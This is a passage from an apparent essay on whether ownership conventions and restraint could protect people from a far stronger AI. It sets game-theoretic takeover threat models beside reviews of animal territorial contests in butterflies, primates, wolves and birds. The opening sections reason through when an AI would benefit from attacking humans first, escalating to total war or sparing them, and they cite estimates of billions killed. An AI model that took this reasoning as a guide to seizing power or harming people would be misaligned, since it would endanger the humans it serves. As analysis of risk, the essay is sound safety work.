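Both sides would prefer a kept promise to a war. But in the second year the AI could expect 0.72 from fighting, while keeping the promise would leave it only 0.25, so humans have no reason to believe the promise. Even getting all of the first year's wealth would not make up for what humans expect to lose in the second. Their best option is to attack at once, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first.

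Goldstein adds that some bargains would change how much power each side has. Letting an AI improve itself a little makes it stronger in the next round of talks, and accepting an off-switch makes it weaker. He suggests slowing the growth of AI abilities, because sudden jumps in power are the hardest to bargain over.

He also worries about how far a war would go once it began. He models this as a choice between limited and total war. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4, and if neither does, each gets 0.1. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

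Human enemies have often stopped at lines that both sides found obvious, such as a coast, a river or the first use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein, following Schelling, argues that such limits work best when each side has something similar to lose. A government spares enemy cities partly so that the enemy will spare its own. An AI might have no cities, civilians or territory, and biological weapons might not affect it. Its data centres might be in human cities, so people couldn't attack the AI without killing people nearby.

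The lack of these focal points reduces L in the restraint inequality. An AI that destroyed a city could expect retaliation, but if humans had nothing equivalent to threaten and the AI expected total war anyway, it would lose little by going further. This is also a problem for Critch, who looks for boundaries that any two parties could recognise. An AI could surely tell where a human body ends, but it might have no body of its own that humans could offer to leave alone in return.

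Goldstein suggests deliberately creating the missing symmetry. People could give AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, or distinguish civilian AIs from military ones. They could also publish a list matching each human city with a particular group of AI computers, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard's work on disarmament. These measures might help while each side can hurt the other, but once w is close to 1, people can no longer hold the computers on the list hostage.

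### An AI that cares a little

The main reply to the pessimists, which Christiano makes in the same comment, is that if an AI gave up almost nothing by sparing people, very little concern for them would be enough to change its choice. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. It could keep Earth habitable by delaying its development by perhaps a month. If leaving people alone were worth even two billionths of its resources to an AI, it would lose on balance by killing them, so V would be negative.

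He argues that concern on this scale is common among humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and honouring gods they doubt exist. He expects the goals of AIs to be messy too, and sees many ways an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it.

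The same argument also works in reverse, because if the stakes are tiny for a superintelligence, a slight dislike of humans or a particular wish to turn Earth into a data centre could be enough to make it kill everyone. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. Another commenter first gave even odds that an AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, but later lowered the figure to about 20 per cent.

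Soares answered that his essay was about an AI that didn't care at all, and that many people had not yet accepted even that case. He thinks getting an AI to care slightly, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the book's supplement, he and Yudkowsky explain why they expect a small amount of care to go wrong.

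Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI's concern for humans to people's concern for nature. Someone who loves wildlife might still remove the parasites that eat their hosts alive if technology made it easy. An AI that liked having humans around might likewise alter them to suit its other tastes. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these outcomes, without predicting any of them, as evidence that few of the ways an AI could care about people are ways people would welcome.

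In another exchange with Soares on this question, Christiano said that when ordinary people try to help a creature and it plainly hates the help, they try something else. He argued that an AI would not need a perfect theory of human welfare to notice that people objected to being killed. Soares still thought an AI could lead people, one agreeable step at a time, to a future they would have rejected at the start. But he became somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and change them, instead of killing them as he had previously expected.

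Most of the failures in the supplement involve an AI that interferes with people to help them. An AI that cared only about not interfering would not edit anyone or grant any wishes. It would have to know where people's boundaries were, which seems easier to get right than what was good for them. The supplement doesn't show how an AI would come to care about either.

### Respect for boundaries as a value

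The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes something close to this attitude in people. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser), he argues that being nice means giving some weight to what others want because they want it. He thinks much of human ethics is about how to treat those whose values differ from one's own.

Carlsmith imagines law-abiding people whose one passion is paperclips and who fill their garages and gardens with them. The neighbours may think this a terrible waste, but they don't break in and put the metal to better use, and most wouldn't even if they were sure to get away with it. He contrasts this restraint with utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about as much well-being as possible. A powerful enough being that strictly followed utilitarianism might replace people with something that produced more pleasure from the same atoms,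 much as Clippy would replace them with paperclips.

Under a convention, an intruder with nothing to fear from the owner would have no reason to give way. Carlsmith's neighbours still have a reason when w is 1 and K and L are zero, because V is lower for them, or even negative, when the prize belongs to someone else.

Unlike a convention, this protection requires some overlap of values, though the overlap can be narrow. The neighbours and the paperclip collectors disagree about nearly all of what is worth making, but they agree that people may do as they like with their own things. An AI could have goals that seem pointless to humans and still share that one value. But it would have to acquire the value somehow, and Carlsmith does not claim that AIs will, or that most intelligent agents would arrive at it on their own. He describes Yudkowsky's picture as a world where only force or ethics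 can make a boundary hold, and where AIs have no ethics to restrain them and humans have no force to stop them.

Carlsmith also sees practical benefits in tolerance, such as avoiding losses from conflict, but he notes that these mostly arise between parties of roughly similar power. He thinks humans and AIs may go through a period when their power is roughly similar, and that people should use it to give AIs a stake in a fair settlement. One reader doubted that the benefits would last even between AIs, since an AI could copy itself instead of winning allies. The reader also worried that AIs that respected boundaries might be outcompeted by ones that only pretended to.

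Sincere respect for boundaries doesn't settle what belongs to whom. In a later version of Carlsmith's story, the paperclip collectors become the most powerful group on Earth without breaking a law. They leave everyone else with secure and very large gardens and turn most of the universe into paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their things, because the distant galaxies never belonged to humanity. An AI that reasoned the same way about the space around the Sun could put up its shell and believe it had respected everyone's boundaries, unless it thought the light that reaches Earth already belonged to someone.

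## Is ownership itself what settles animal contests?

Biologists agree that an animal holding a territory usually keeps it when a rival turns up, but they disagree about why. On the convention view, the rival leaves because the other animal got there first, so even a weak owner would be safe. Sceptics think owners win because they are stronger or more determined, so an owner who was neither would lose. People facing a much stronger AI would be weak owners, so it matters to them which side is right.

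The effects of strength and ownership are hard to tell apart because strong animals tend to become owners. One way to separate them is to remove an owner, let another animal move in, and then return the first. Both animals are about as strong as before, but the original owner is now the intruder. If ownership alone decides the contest, the new owner should win.

### Davies's butterflies

The zoologist Nick Davies tried this with speckled wood butterflies in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, in the summer of 1976. Sridhar interviewed him about it forty years later in *Revisiting Davies 1978* (2018). Male speckled woods perch in sunlit patches and wait for females. When another male flies in, the two spiral around each other for a few seconds, and then the intruder goes back to the canopy.

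Some biologists at the time thought that butterflies were only spacing themselves out, so Davies first had to show that intruders wanted the sunspots. He netted the owners, and each time another male came down from the canopy, settled in the sunspot and began to defend it. Davies then released the original owner, and the newcomer won every contest, even when the owner had been there for hours and the newcomer for only a minute or two. This astonished Davies, who had expected a newcomer to be easy to evict at first and harder the longer it stayed.

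The net might have weakened the owners, so Davies also released some of them onto empty sunspots, which they quickly took back. He also tried to slip a second male into an occupied sunspot without the owner noticing, but managed it only five times. When the two males met, they fought far harder than usual, as the hawk-dove game predicts when both animals think they are the owner. Davies hadn't known of Maynard Smith and Parker's paper when he started, but theorists eagerly took up his results, and the speckled wood became the standard example of the Bourgeois rule.

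But his control showed only that a netted male could fly back to an empty sunspot, not that he could still win a contest. Sunspots were also so plentiful that most of the canopy males eventually got one, and Davies compared the sunspots to seats on a bus. A returning owner might therefore have given up for the reason Grafen gave, rather than because he recognised the newcomer's claim.

### Owners that won their places back

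In *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, Wickman and Wiklund (1983) reported a different result from Sweden. They filmed and timed males' fights over sunspots. Fights averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days, but only about 10 seconds after a week. In 17 cases, an owner left for a few minutes without being netted, then returned and regained the sunspot from a newcomer. They suggested that sunspots attract more butterflies in cool weather, which would make them more valuable early in the season.

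A male that leaves his sunspot for a few minutes may still behave as its owner when he returns. *Knowledge is power for the sun spot owners* (2011), a naturalist's blog post, describes a male in a cemetery that chased off two rivals while a third settled on his sunny dock leaf. If he and the third male both behave as owners, both will fight under the Bourgeois rule, which doesn't predict a winner. The Swedish cases therefore don't refute the rule by themselves, but they show that a few minutes in a sunspot, which were enough to guarantee victory in Oxford, aren't always enough.

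In 1998 Stutt and Willmer proposed that the warmer male wins. A newcomer that had been basking would have an advantage over a male that had cooled in a net, which would explain Davies's result without any convention. Davies had not considered this, because the males in the canopy were in warm sunshine too.

In *Residency effects in animal contests*, Kemp and Wiklund (2004) tested both ideas in experiments on two populations of speckled wood butterflies. They ruled out body temperature and concluded that these butterflies do not use residency as an arbitrary way of settling contests. They proposed instead that naturally aggressive males win sunspots and so accumulate as residents, and that each victory makes the next one more likely.

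This explains why residents usually beat intruders, and why the Swedish owners won their places back. But it doesn't explain why Davies's owners lost every time, since they should have been the more aggressive males. The netting, or how easy it was to find other sunspots, may account for that.

### What makes a male persist

Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, released two males at once into a large outdoor cage with a single big sunspot, so neither had a prior claim. The males fought at least three times before the researchers declared a winner. In 127 trials, neither weight nor age predicted which male won, and no loser reversed the result.

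The researchers then released a virgin female into the cage. The winner mated with her in 82 trials and the loser in 45. Almost all of the winner's advantage came from females that a male saw in the sunspot. Winners mated with 48 of these females and losers with 6. Of the females seen outside it, winners mated with 14 and losers with 17. A male without a sunspot therefore still had about a 35 per cent chance of mating, and Bergman and colleagues thought this might be why these butterflies do not show Grafen's desperado effect.

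In 2010 Bergman and two colleagues reported an experiment that separated ownership from motivation. *Knowledge is power for the sun spot owners* describes how they again let two males compete, then took the winner out and left the loser in possession for 30 minutes. During that time, thirty of the losers repeatedly met a female and thirty met none. Then the winner came back. Losers that had met a female won half of their rematches, which were longer and more intense than usual. When the loser had met none, the original winner usually won, and did so quickly.

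The table compares these results with two simple rules. The second rule assumes that the first owner was the stronger of the two males.

| When the first owner returned | Winner if the occupant always wins | Winner if the stronger male always wins | Actual winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, after netting | Newcomer | First owner | Newcomer, every time |
| Sweden, after a natural absence | Newcomer | First owner | First owner, in 17 cases |
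| Cage, loser alone for 30 minutes | Loser | First owner | First owner, usually |
| Cage, loser met a female | Loser | First owner | Each half the time |

Neither rule fits every row. The last two rows are the most informative because the losers in both had held the sunspot for the same length of time. They differed only in their experience with females, so that experience must have made them persist. In terms of the hawk-dove game, meeting a female raised V for the male.

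Personality seems to matter too. Kaiser, Merckx and Van Dyck (2019), in *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*, tested 106 male speckled woods before letting them compete, and found that the more active and exploratory males were more likely to win. The researchers had also put a small red or green mark on each male to tell them apart, and the red males won more often. A coloured dot has nothing to do with strength, so this looks like an uncorrelated asymmetry settling a contest. But speckled woods lack receptors for red, and they would have to be within about 20 centimetres of each other to see the marks at all. If colour made no difference, a result this strong would still turn up about once in 24 experiments, and Kaiser and colleagues tested several other traits at the same time. (Davies had marked his butterflies with coloured spots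 as well. He told Sridhar that he should have checked whether the colours affected who won.)

Most specialists have given up the original interpretation. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) concludes that owners tend to win mainly because they fight better or value the prize more. *male speckled wood butterflies fighting*, a textbook video from Oxford University Press, tells students that biologists have rejected the claim that the resident always wins. Davies himself told Sridhar that he had been too quick to adopt it.

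The claim lasted longer in economics. Gintis's 2007 paper on private property appeared three years after Kemp and Wiklund's experiments, yet Econlib quotes him as saying that perhaps no test was "more elegant and unambiguous" than Davies's. The later cage experiment supports Gintis's own model better than Davies's test does, since owners in that model hold on to things because they value them more.

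Finding a difference between owners and intruders doesn't show that it decides their contests, because researchers who measure enough traits will probably find a difference somewhere. This weakens the case for strength, since critics of the convention view often point out that careful study nearly always finds some difference. *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?* (Takeuchi, 2016) reviews the differences found in butterflies. Owners were larger than intruders in seven species and smaller in one, and size made no difference in several others, including the speckled wood. Owners were older in some species and younger in others.

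### Whether the butterflies are fighting at all

Takeuchi has a more basic objection to both sides. Butterflies have no teeth, horns or claws, so a male can hardly hurt a rival. If an owner chases an intruder, the intruder could ignore him and stay, and the owner would only tire himself. In the hawk-dove game, C (the harm from losing a fight) is close to zero, so neither male has a reason to leave.

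Takeuchi and Muramatsu (2026), in *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies*, suggest that each male chases the other because it might be a female, not because they are competing for the sunspot. As the chase goes on, this becomes less likely, and eventually one male gives up. He then flees, because whatever is still following him might be a predator. An owner has had time to learn that his sunspot is fairly safe, so he chases for longer and appears to have defended his territory.

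Territorial male butterflies also chase birds, falling leaves and thrown pebbles, so they are not careful about what they pursue. In an experiment with the Old World swallowtail, males used their legs to touch the wing bases of flapping specimens of both sexes, which is an early step in mating. The 2010 cage experiment also fits this account, because a male that has just met females in a sunspot has more reason to expect that the next butterfly will be female.

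Takeuchi and Muramatsu reviewed the experiments on how butterflies respond to males and females, and found none whose results require butterflies to recognise rivals. They don't claim to have proved that butterflies can't. But if they are right, Davies's results were never good evidence for the Bourgeois rule, and the later results are not good evidence against it, because the rule is a way of avoiding injury and these butterflies cannot injure each other.

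### Baboons and lions

Baboons can inflict serious injuries, so any restraint they show is more relevant. In Kummer's experiment, two hamadryas males each left the other's female alone.

Kummer and a colleague later investigated when a rival holds back, using a colony of six males and six females. They first measured how much each animal liked each possible partner by letting it choose between members of the opposite sex. They then put a rival together with an owner and his female. Among males of middle and low rank, the rival held back more when the female had a stronger preference for her owner. The two highest-ranking males did not follow this pattern. How much either male liked the female made no difference to whether the rival respected the pair.

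The researchers reasoned that a rival who took a female that preferred another male would have to keep herding her and might still lose her. In the restraint inequality, her preference raises K or lowers V. If she doesn't want her present owner, an attack might free her to choose the rival, so a male that cannot rely on his rank benefits from noticing whom she prefers.

This explanation may also cover the earlier experiment, because each female may have come to prefer the male she had just spent fifteen minutes with. The rival would then have been responding to her preference rather than to the other male's possession of her. Most kinds of property have no preference about who owns them, so the same explanation wouldn't apply. The colony was also small, and the exception for high rank is based on just two males.

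Male lions are the other standard example among large animals, and Craig Packer and Anne Pusey described their contests in 1982. Lions meet the conditions of the hawk-dove game much better than butterflies do. A fight between two adult males can end in serious injury, so C is large compared with the stakes of each dispute, which Grafen noted are small. A male that gives way today may also be the first to reach a female next time.

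But lions that share a pride also have reason to avoid fighting because they need each other to keep outside males away. A lion that injured a companion over one female could lose the whole pride to strangers. That loss belongs in L, so the lions' restraint might reflect the value of an ally as much as any rule about who came first.

### The contests that never start

Most of these studies recorded who won. Kokko and colleagues point out that this is a poor way to measure respect for ownership, because an intruder that respects the owner will not start a fight. Counting only fights therefore leaves out the encounters in which respect had its effect.

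One example is a 1994 study by Turner of fighting tactics in a cichlid fish. Because the study was about fighting, Turner excluded the 95 per cent of cases in which the intruder retreated without a fight. To see how much difference this can make, suppose that owners and intruders meet 1,000 times, intruders retreat 950 times, and owners win 30 of the 50 fights. Owners then win only 60 per cent of fights, but they keep their territory in 98 per cent of encounters.

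Counting wins can also exaggerate respect for ownership. If intruders attacked at every opportunity but owners were much stronger, owners would still win most of the time, and a researcher who looked only at the results might conclude that intruders deferred to them. Kokko and colleagues think this may have happened in the contests Kemp and Wiklund observed between speckled wood butterflies. Those contests began immediately, which suggests that intruders did not respect ownership, and residents could have won because the better fighters had already taken the sunspots.

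It would also be a mistake to count every retreat as respect because, as Grafen had noted, some animals that approach a territory and then leave never meant to challenge anyone.

Umbers, Osborne and Keogh (2012), in *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome*, studied how fights start and end in the tawny dragon, an Australian lizard. They varied which lizard was the resident and the relative size of the two. Size, residency and starting the fight all affected who won, but residency was the best predictor of who started it, which recording only the winners would not have shown.

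### Ownership as one cue among several

Birds provide better evidence that ownership has some effect of its own. In *Dominance, prior occupancy and Winter residency in the great tit (Parus major)*, Sandell and Smith kept great tits in aviaries and controlled which birds arrived first. Between birds of the same age, the earlier arrival became dominant. When two birds of different ages arrived together, the older one dominated. A young bird that arrived before an older one often became dominant, especially if it was large compared with the older bird. Arriving first could therefore make up for a moderate disadvantage.

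That still leaves open why ownership helps. A pure convention should take effect at once, as it seemed to in Davies's sunspots, because an animal either arrived first or didn't. Krebs found a gradual effect in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*. He removed pairs of great tits from their territories, let other pairs move in, and then released the original pairs. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win. These contests were also longer and more often physical than those between residents and ordinary intruders, as one would expect when both pairs have some claim.

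The gradual change suggests that birds fight harder for a territory as they learn its value. Davies thought butterflies might be different, because a sunspot moves across the woodland floor and its owner can never get to know it well. Who was there first might then be the best cue available. However, Takeuchi reports in a review that male hairstreak butterflies that have held a territory for longer also chase for longer and tend to win, and that Kemp and Wiklund found something similar in speckled wood butterflies.

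Ownership doesn't help in every species. *Asymmetric contests over resources for survival and migration* describes a field experiment in which researchers gave bluethroats, small migratory songbirds, as much food as they could eat. Arriving first made no difference at either of the two sites. Where the birds moulted, lean birds beat fat ones, probably because they were hungrier. At a stop during migration, larger birds dominated smaller ones.

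Kokko and colleagues found that fighting ability appeared to matter more than ownership in most studies that compared the two. Strong effects of ownership tended to appear in three situations: when the contestants were about the same size, when stronger animals had accumulated as owners, and when holding the place helped an animal fight, as a burrow can by giving it a better position. Only the first situation gives ownership much chance to act independently of fighting ability, and even then the owner may win because it wants the place more.

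The researchers nevertheless defend a role for convention. An animal population might first have adopted a rule that favoured owners, and differences in strength might then have reinforced it. Finding that today's owners are stronger would not rule this out. The contest experiments cannot show which came first. To find out, biologists would have to compare related species and work out how their behaviour evolved.

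### When the intruder wins

A pure convention could just as well favour intruders, so cases where owners give way to intruders as a rule would be some of the clearest evidence that animals use arbitrary rules. Kokko and colleagues knew of only two. One was a social spider, *Oecobius civitas*, which Burgess described in 1976. A spider driven out of its crevice may run into another spider's, and the occupant then leaves to find a new one, so a single disturbance can set off a series of moves. The other was the goldeye, a North American freshwater fish, which Fernet and Smith studied in captivity in the same year.

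Both cases are weak. Kokko and colleagues cite later work by Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams that questions the spider example. An occupant that bolts when something rushes into its crevice might be fleeing danger rather than giving up its home under a rule. The goldeye were captive, so they may have behaved differently from fish that could swim away and settle elsewhere.

The scarcity of reversed cases counts against the simplest version of the convention view. It counts less than it might seem, because Kokko's simulations show how populations could come to favour owners even without differences in strength. But no experiment described here has clearly shown an animal deferring to ownership alone, with strength and motivation ruled out. Kemp and Wiklund suspect that animals in the wild rarely or never settle contests by a truly arbitrary rule.

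There is much better evidence that ownership is one influence among several, especially from the great tits and the tawny dragons. A weaker holder can sometimes keep its place because it was there first. But the rivals in these experiments belonged to the same species and differed only moderately in strength, so the experiments didn't test whether ownership can protect a holder that would almost certainly lose a fight.

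## Do boundaries hold between unequal groups and different species?

A superintelligence would be far stronger than people and might need quite different things. Groups that greatly outnumber their neighbours, and species that live side by side with little in common, are therefore closer comparisons than evenly matched groups. Evenly matched groups are still a useful starting point, because the boundaries between them are the easiest to maintain.

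### Equal neighbours

Many territorial animals are less aggressive towards neighbours than towards strangers, which biologists call the dear enemy effect. In the 1970s the Canadian biologists Bruce Falls and Ronald Brooks tested it on white-throated sparrows, whose males sing to keep others out. When they played a neighbour's song from a loudspeaker on that neighbour's side of a male's territory, he responded less strongly than he did to a stranger's song from the same spot. But when they played the same song from the opposite edge, he reacted much as he would to a stranger.

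The sparrow put up with the neighbour only while the neighbour seemed to be in his usual place, so the sparrow's tolerance wasn't just familiarity with the voice. This is better evidence of a boundary than the butterfly contests, because the owner's response depended on where the other bird was.

Biologists have two main explanations for why territory owners are less aggressive towards neighbours than towards strangers. *Dear Enemies Elicit Lower Androgen Responses to Territorial Challenges than Unfamiliar Intruders*, a study of a cichlid fish, describes both. The first is that neighbours already know each other's strength from earlier meetings, so they have little to learn from another fight. The second is that strangers are a greater threat. A stranger without a territory may take the owner's territory and his mates, while a neighbour already has a territory and is mainly a rival for mates.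 According to *Vocal Complexity Constrains the Dear Enemy Effect*, most of the evidence favours the threat explanation.

In the restraint inequality, a second territory has a lower V than the first because a sparrow can't make much use of two. That would also hold for an AI whose needs had a limit, but not for the one Yudkowsky describes, which would want the last of the sunlight almost as much as the first.

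The effect can also change over a breeding season. Briefer, Rybak and Aubin (2010), in *Are Unfamiliar Neighbours Considered to Be Dear-Enemies?*, played recorded songs to male skylarks, which responded less aggressively to neighbours than to strangers. But *Extra-Pair Mating and Evolution of Cooperative Neighbourhoods* describes how males treated neighbours no better than strangers early in the season, while they were settling and finding mates. In the middle of the season, they became less aggressive towards neighbours only. Aggression between neighbours rose again once the fledglings could look after themselves.

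By then the males had known each other longer than ever, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The paper suggests that a male holds back while his neighbor's nest may contain some of his own young. Even if that explanation is wrong, the skylarks stopped holding back once restraint was no longer worthwhile.

Some species treat neighbours worse than strangers. Schradin and Schneider, in *The nasty neighbour in the striped mouse (Rhabdomys pumilio) steals paternity*, found this in an African mouse whose males father young with neighbouring females. Banded mongooses, whose groups compete with neighbouring groups, also treat neighbours worse. Schradin and Schneider predict that "nasty neighbours" will be most common where neighbours father the most young in each other's families. A neighbour is a "dear enemy", treated less aggressively than a stranger, when he has less to gain from trespassing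 than a stranger does, and long acquaintance doesn't guarantee that.

### Unequal groups of one species

Chimpanzees are a harder case because the balance of power between neighbours can change from one hour to the next. Males stay for life in the community where they were born and defend its territory together, but during the day its members split into small parties. Eight males from one community may therefore meet a single male from another, even if the two communities are equal in size.

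In 2001, Wilson, Hauser and Wrangham tested how much numbers matter by playing wild chimpanzees the call of a single male from outside their community. Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues report in *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (2022) that only parties with at least three adult males approached the loudspeaker. These males called back in chorus and approached together.

Wilson, Britton and Franks, in *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle*, explained the results with a theory of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Suppose that every fighter can attack any opponent, so each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies. If A and B are the numbers on each side and all fighters are equally good, A² − B² stays the same throughout the fight. A side's strength therefore grows with the square of its numbers, and a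 larger side that fights to the end finishes with √(A² − B²) survivors. This gives the following losses:

| Attackers for each defender | Attackers' strength relative to defenders' | Attackers lost for each defender killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.06 |

Superior numbers therefore both raise w and lower K. According to Lemoine and colleagues, the model and the playback results together suggest that chimpanzees enter a contest when they outnumber the other side by at least 1.5 to 1. Two males who hear one stranger may be cautious, despite outnumbering him two to one, because a call doesn't reveal how many silent companions the caller has. If the listeners allowed for one companion, they would need three males to reach 1.5 to 1.

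The value of what was at stake seems to have mattered less than the number of males. *Ecological and social factors affect the occurrence and outcomes of intergroup encounters* studied the Kanyawara chimpanzee community in Uganda. When these chimpanzees heard outsiders, they were more likely to call back and approach if their party contained more males. They were less likely to call back when more food was at stake, and less likely to approach when more mates were at stake. Gintis's model, in which owners fight harder for what they value more, doesn't predict this.

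### What happens when one side is much stronger

*Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) compiled records of killings from 18 chimpanzee communities. Researchers had observed 58 killings, inferred 41 and suspected 53, by killers from 15 of the communities. About two thirds were attacks on members of other communities. In the 30 of these attacks where researchers knew how many adults and adolescents were on each side, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one.

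The survey didn't support the claim by some anthropologists that people had caused the violence by feeding some of the chimpanzees and cutting down forest around others. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo, a fairly undisturbed site in Uganda where nobody had fed the animals, and there were no killings at Bossou in Guinea, the site that people had altered most. Killings were more frequent in communities with more males and at sites with more chimpanzees per square kilometre. Wilson and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees kill to eliminate rivals when they can do so at little risk to themselves.

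The eight-to-one figure comes only from attacks that ended in a death, so it can't show how often a large party met a lone neighbour and left him alone. Most encounters between communities are exchanges of calls at a distance. In the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, observers saw regular clashes between communities but no killings in the first 18 years. So chimpanzee boundaries hold on most days, even if they hold because each side is unsure how many males the other has.

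The Ngogo community shows how much an attacker can gain when that uncertainty is gone. Its members killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups between 1998 and 2008, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 the community took over land there. Mitani, Watts and Amsler reported the expansion in 2010, and it came to 6.4 square kilometres, or 22 per cent more territory. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, compared the three years before the expansion with the three years after it:

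| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Chance of an infant dying before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Offspring reaching age three, for a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

The trees within the community's range bore no more fruit than before, so better fruit crops don't explain the change. Females also weren't simply replacing infants they had lost, since fewer infants were dying. But this was a single expansion by an unusually large community, and it involved few infants. Wood and colleagues estimate that infants were 5.7 times as likely to die at any given time before the expansion as after it, though the true figure could plausibly be from 1.5 to 21.5.

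They suggest that the gain came from mothers having more to eat and from there being fewer neighbours left to kill their infants. The second reason has nothing to do with the land, so part of V came from removing the neighbours. Soares makes the same point about people who might build a rival AI, and the Ngogo case suggests that an attacker can benefit in this way without planning to.

In these attacks, a party of eight chimpanzees had almost nothing to fear from a lone victim, so C and K were close to zero. L was small too, because chimpanzee communities don't trade with each other or defend each other, and every killing left the neighbours less able to retaliate. The pessimists expect a superintelligence to have much the same advantage over people. People could be as vulnerable as the lone victim even if they were as strong as the AI overall, because they are scattered, and many copies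 of an AI could act together against one company or one town.

Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, but they are far more peaceful. The 2014 survey recorded one suspected killing in a combined 92 years of observation of four bonobo communities, compared with about one killing in every three years of observation for chimpanzees. In *Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees* (Weiler, 2014), the primatologist Frans de Waal says that bonobos mingle peacefully across territorial borders.

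Wilson and colleagues attribute at least some of the difference to ecology. Bonobos seem able to stay in larger parties, so attackers seldom find one alone. If so, bonobo boundaries are safer partly because bonobos rarely get the chance to attack at little risk. That may explain why they don't kill each other, but it hardly explains why they mingle, and it doesn't show how bonobos would treat a lone neighbour they could easily overpower.

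### The empty land between wolf packs

Fear can also keep both groups away from a boundary. The biologist David Mech tracked wolf packs in northeastern Minnesota, where packs mark their territories with scent and spend little time in the strips of land between them. He found that most wolves killed by other wolves died near the edges of their territories. Deer survived longer in the strips because a pack that hunted there risked meeting its neighbors.

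Under this kind of peace, both wolf packs go without some of the deer, whereas under the Bourgeois rule the intruder gives way and the owner still gets the prize. The arrangement also depended on how hungry the wolves were. When deer became scarce, starving packs trespassed more often, and more wolves died in fights, as one would expect from Grafen's desperado effect.

For humans and AI, an empty strip might be a place or a kind of activity that both sides avoided, such as tampering with the other's power supply. Both sides would have to be afraid, since a pack with nothing to fear from its neighbours would have no reason to leave the deer in the strip alone.

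### Boundaries between species

Animals of different species often want different things. This makes them a closer match for agents with very different values than neighbouring wolf packs, which want the same deer.

The best data come from birds. In *Competition and hybridization drive interspecific territoriality in birds*, Drury, Cowen and Grether (2020) searched for every published report of North American perching birds defending territories against other species. Counting only pairs of species with more than one such report, they found 81 pairs involving 104 species, nearly a third of the continent's perching birds. Most of these species defended territory against only one other. For example, dusky flycatchers may defend their territories against gray flycatchers, and song sparrows against Bewick's wrens, which belong to a different family.

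Biologists used to regard most such behaviour as a mistake, in which a bird takes a similar-looking species for its own. If that were all, it should fade as the two species evolved to tell each other apart, and it should be rarest where they meet most often. Drury and colleagues compared the territorial pairs with about 1,500 other pairs that lived in the same areas, and found the opposite. Birds were more likely to defend territories against another species if the two

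- often bred in the same habitat,
- were of similar weight,
- both nested in tree holes that they didn't make themselves, which are often scarce, or
- sometimes interbred, so that males of the two species competed for females.

When the researchers left out two species that raid other birds' nests, similar ways of finding food also made a territorial boundary more likely.

Some cases of territoriality between species are probably mistakes. Cowen, Drury and Grether (2020), in *Multiple routes to interspecific territoriality in sister species*, studied species that are each other's closest relatives and concluded that some misdirect aggression meant for their own kind, while others are competing. Territorial pairs that didn't interbreed shared much of their breeding range. Boundaries may have made it possible for them to live in the same place.

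Boundaries between birds tend to appear where the birds need the same things. A bird rarely keeps out a species that eats and nests differently. Their territories overlap, and each ignores the other's. This works well for both as long as neither damages the habitat the other needs.

Agents with different values can still need the same things. Thompson's paperclip maximiser shares no values with the owners of zinc, yet it wants their metal. Most goals an AI might have would require energy, land and materials, which people also need. The competing birds are therefore a better comparison for humans and AI than the ones that ignore each other, and they give some support to the idea that two very different parties could keep a boundary.

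### Which species yields

A boundary can exist while one side gets nearly all the good land. Drury and colleagues couldn't say which species usually yields, because field studies don't record it consistently. Martin, Freshwater and Ghalambor (2017), in *The outcomes of most aggressive interactions among closely related bird species*, collected the results of 26,212 aggressive encounters of all kinds between 270 pairs of related species. In 80 per cent of the pairs, one species won at least 80 per cent of the time, and in almost half the pairs it won every time. Where they had records from more than one location, the same species nearly always won more encounters at each one.

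Suppose that owners always won and that each species was the owner half the time. Each species would then win about half its contests. The actual results are so one-sided that which species a bird belonged to must usually have mattered more than who was there first. (Many of these encounters were over carcasses, flowers or insects fleeing from army ants, where ownership may be unclear, so contests over nesting territories could be more even.)

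Size explains much of the pattern. In *When David Beats Goliath*, the larger species dominated in 201 of 246 pairs and the smaller one in 43. Size was less of an advantage between distantly related species. A small species that has evolved separately for a long time may have other ways to fight. This offers people little comfort, since an AI would differ from them in many ways and would presumably be better at most things that matter in a conflict.

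Experience makes these encounters more peaceful. At bird feeders across North America, species that often share a habitat fight less than expected from their numbers, and when they do fight, the same species wins more consistently. The weaker birds seem to have learned whom to avoid. Hall's simulations of repeated contests, described earlier, produced a similar peace through dominance.

Martin and colleagues explain that the weaker species doesn't lose everything, because it can often live on resources too poor for the stronger one to use or defend. A smaller bird needs less food, so a thin patch of flowers may be enough for it. By analogy, people might keep whatever an AI couldn't use. But this protection would shrink whenever the AI found a use for something new, and the stronger species doesn't recognise any claim by the weaker one to the patches it leaves undefended.

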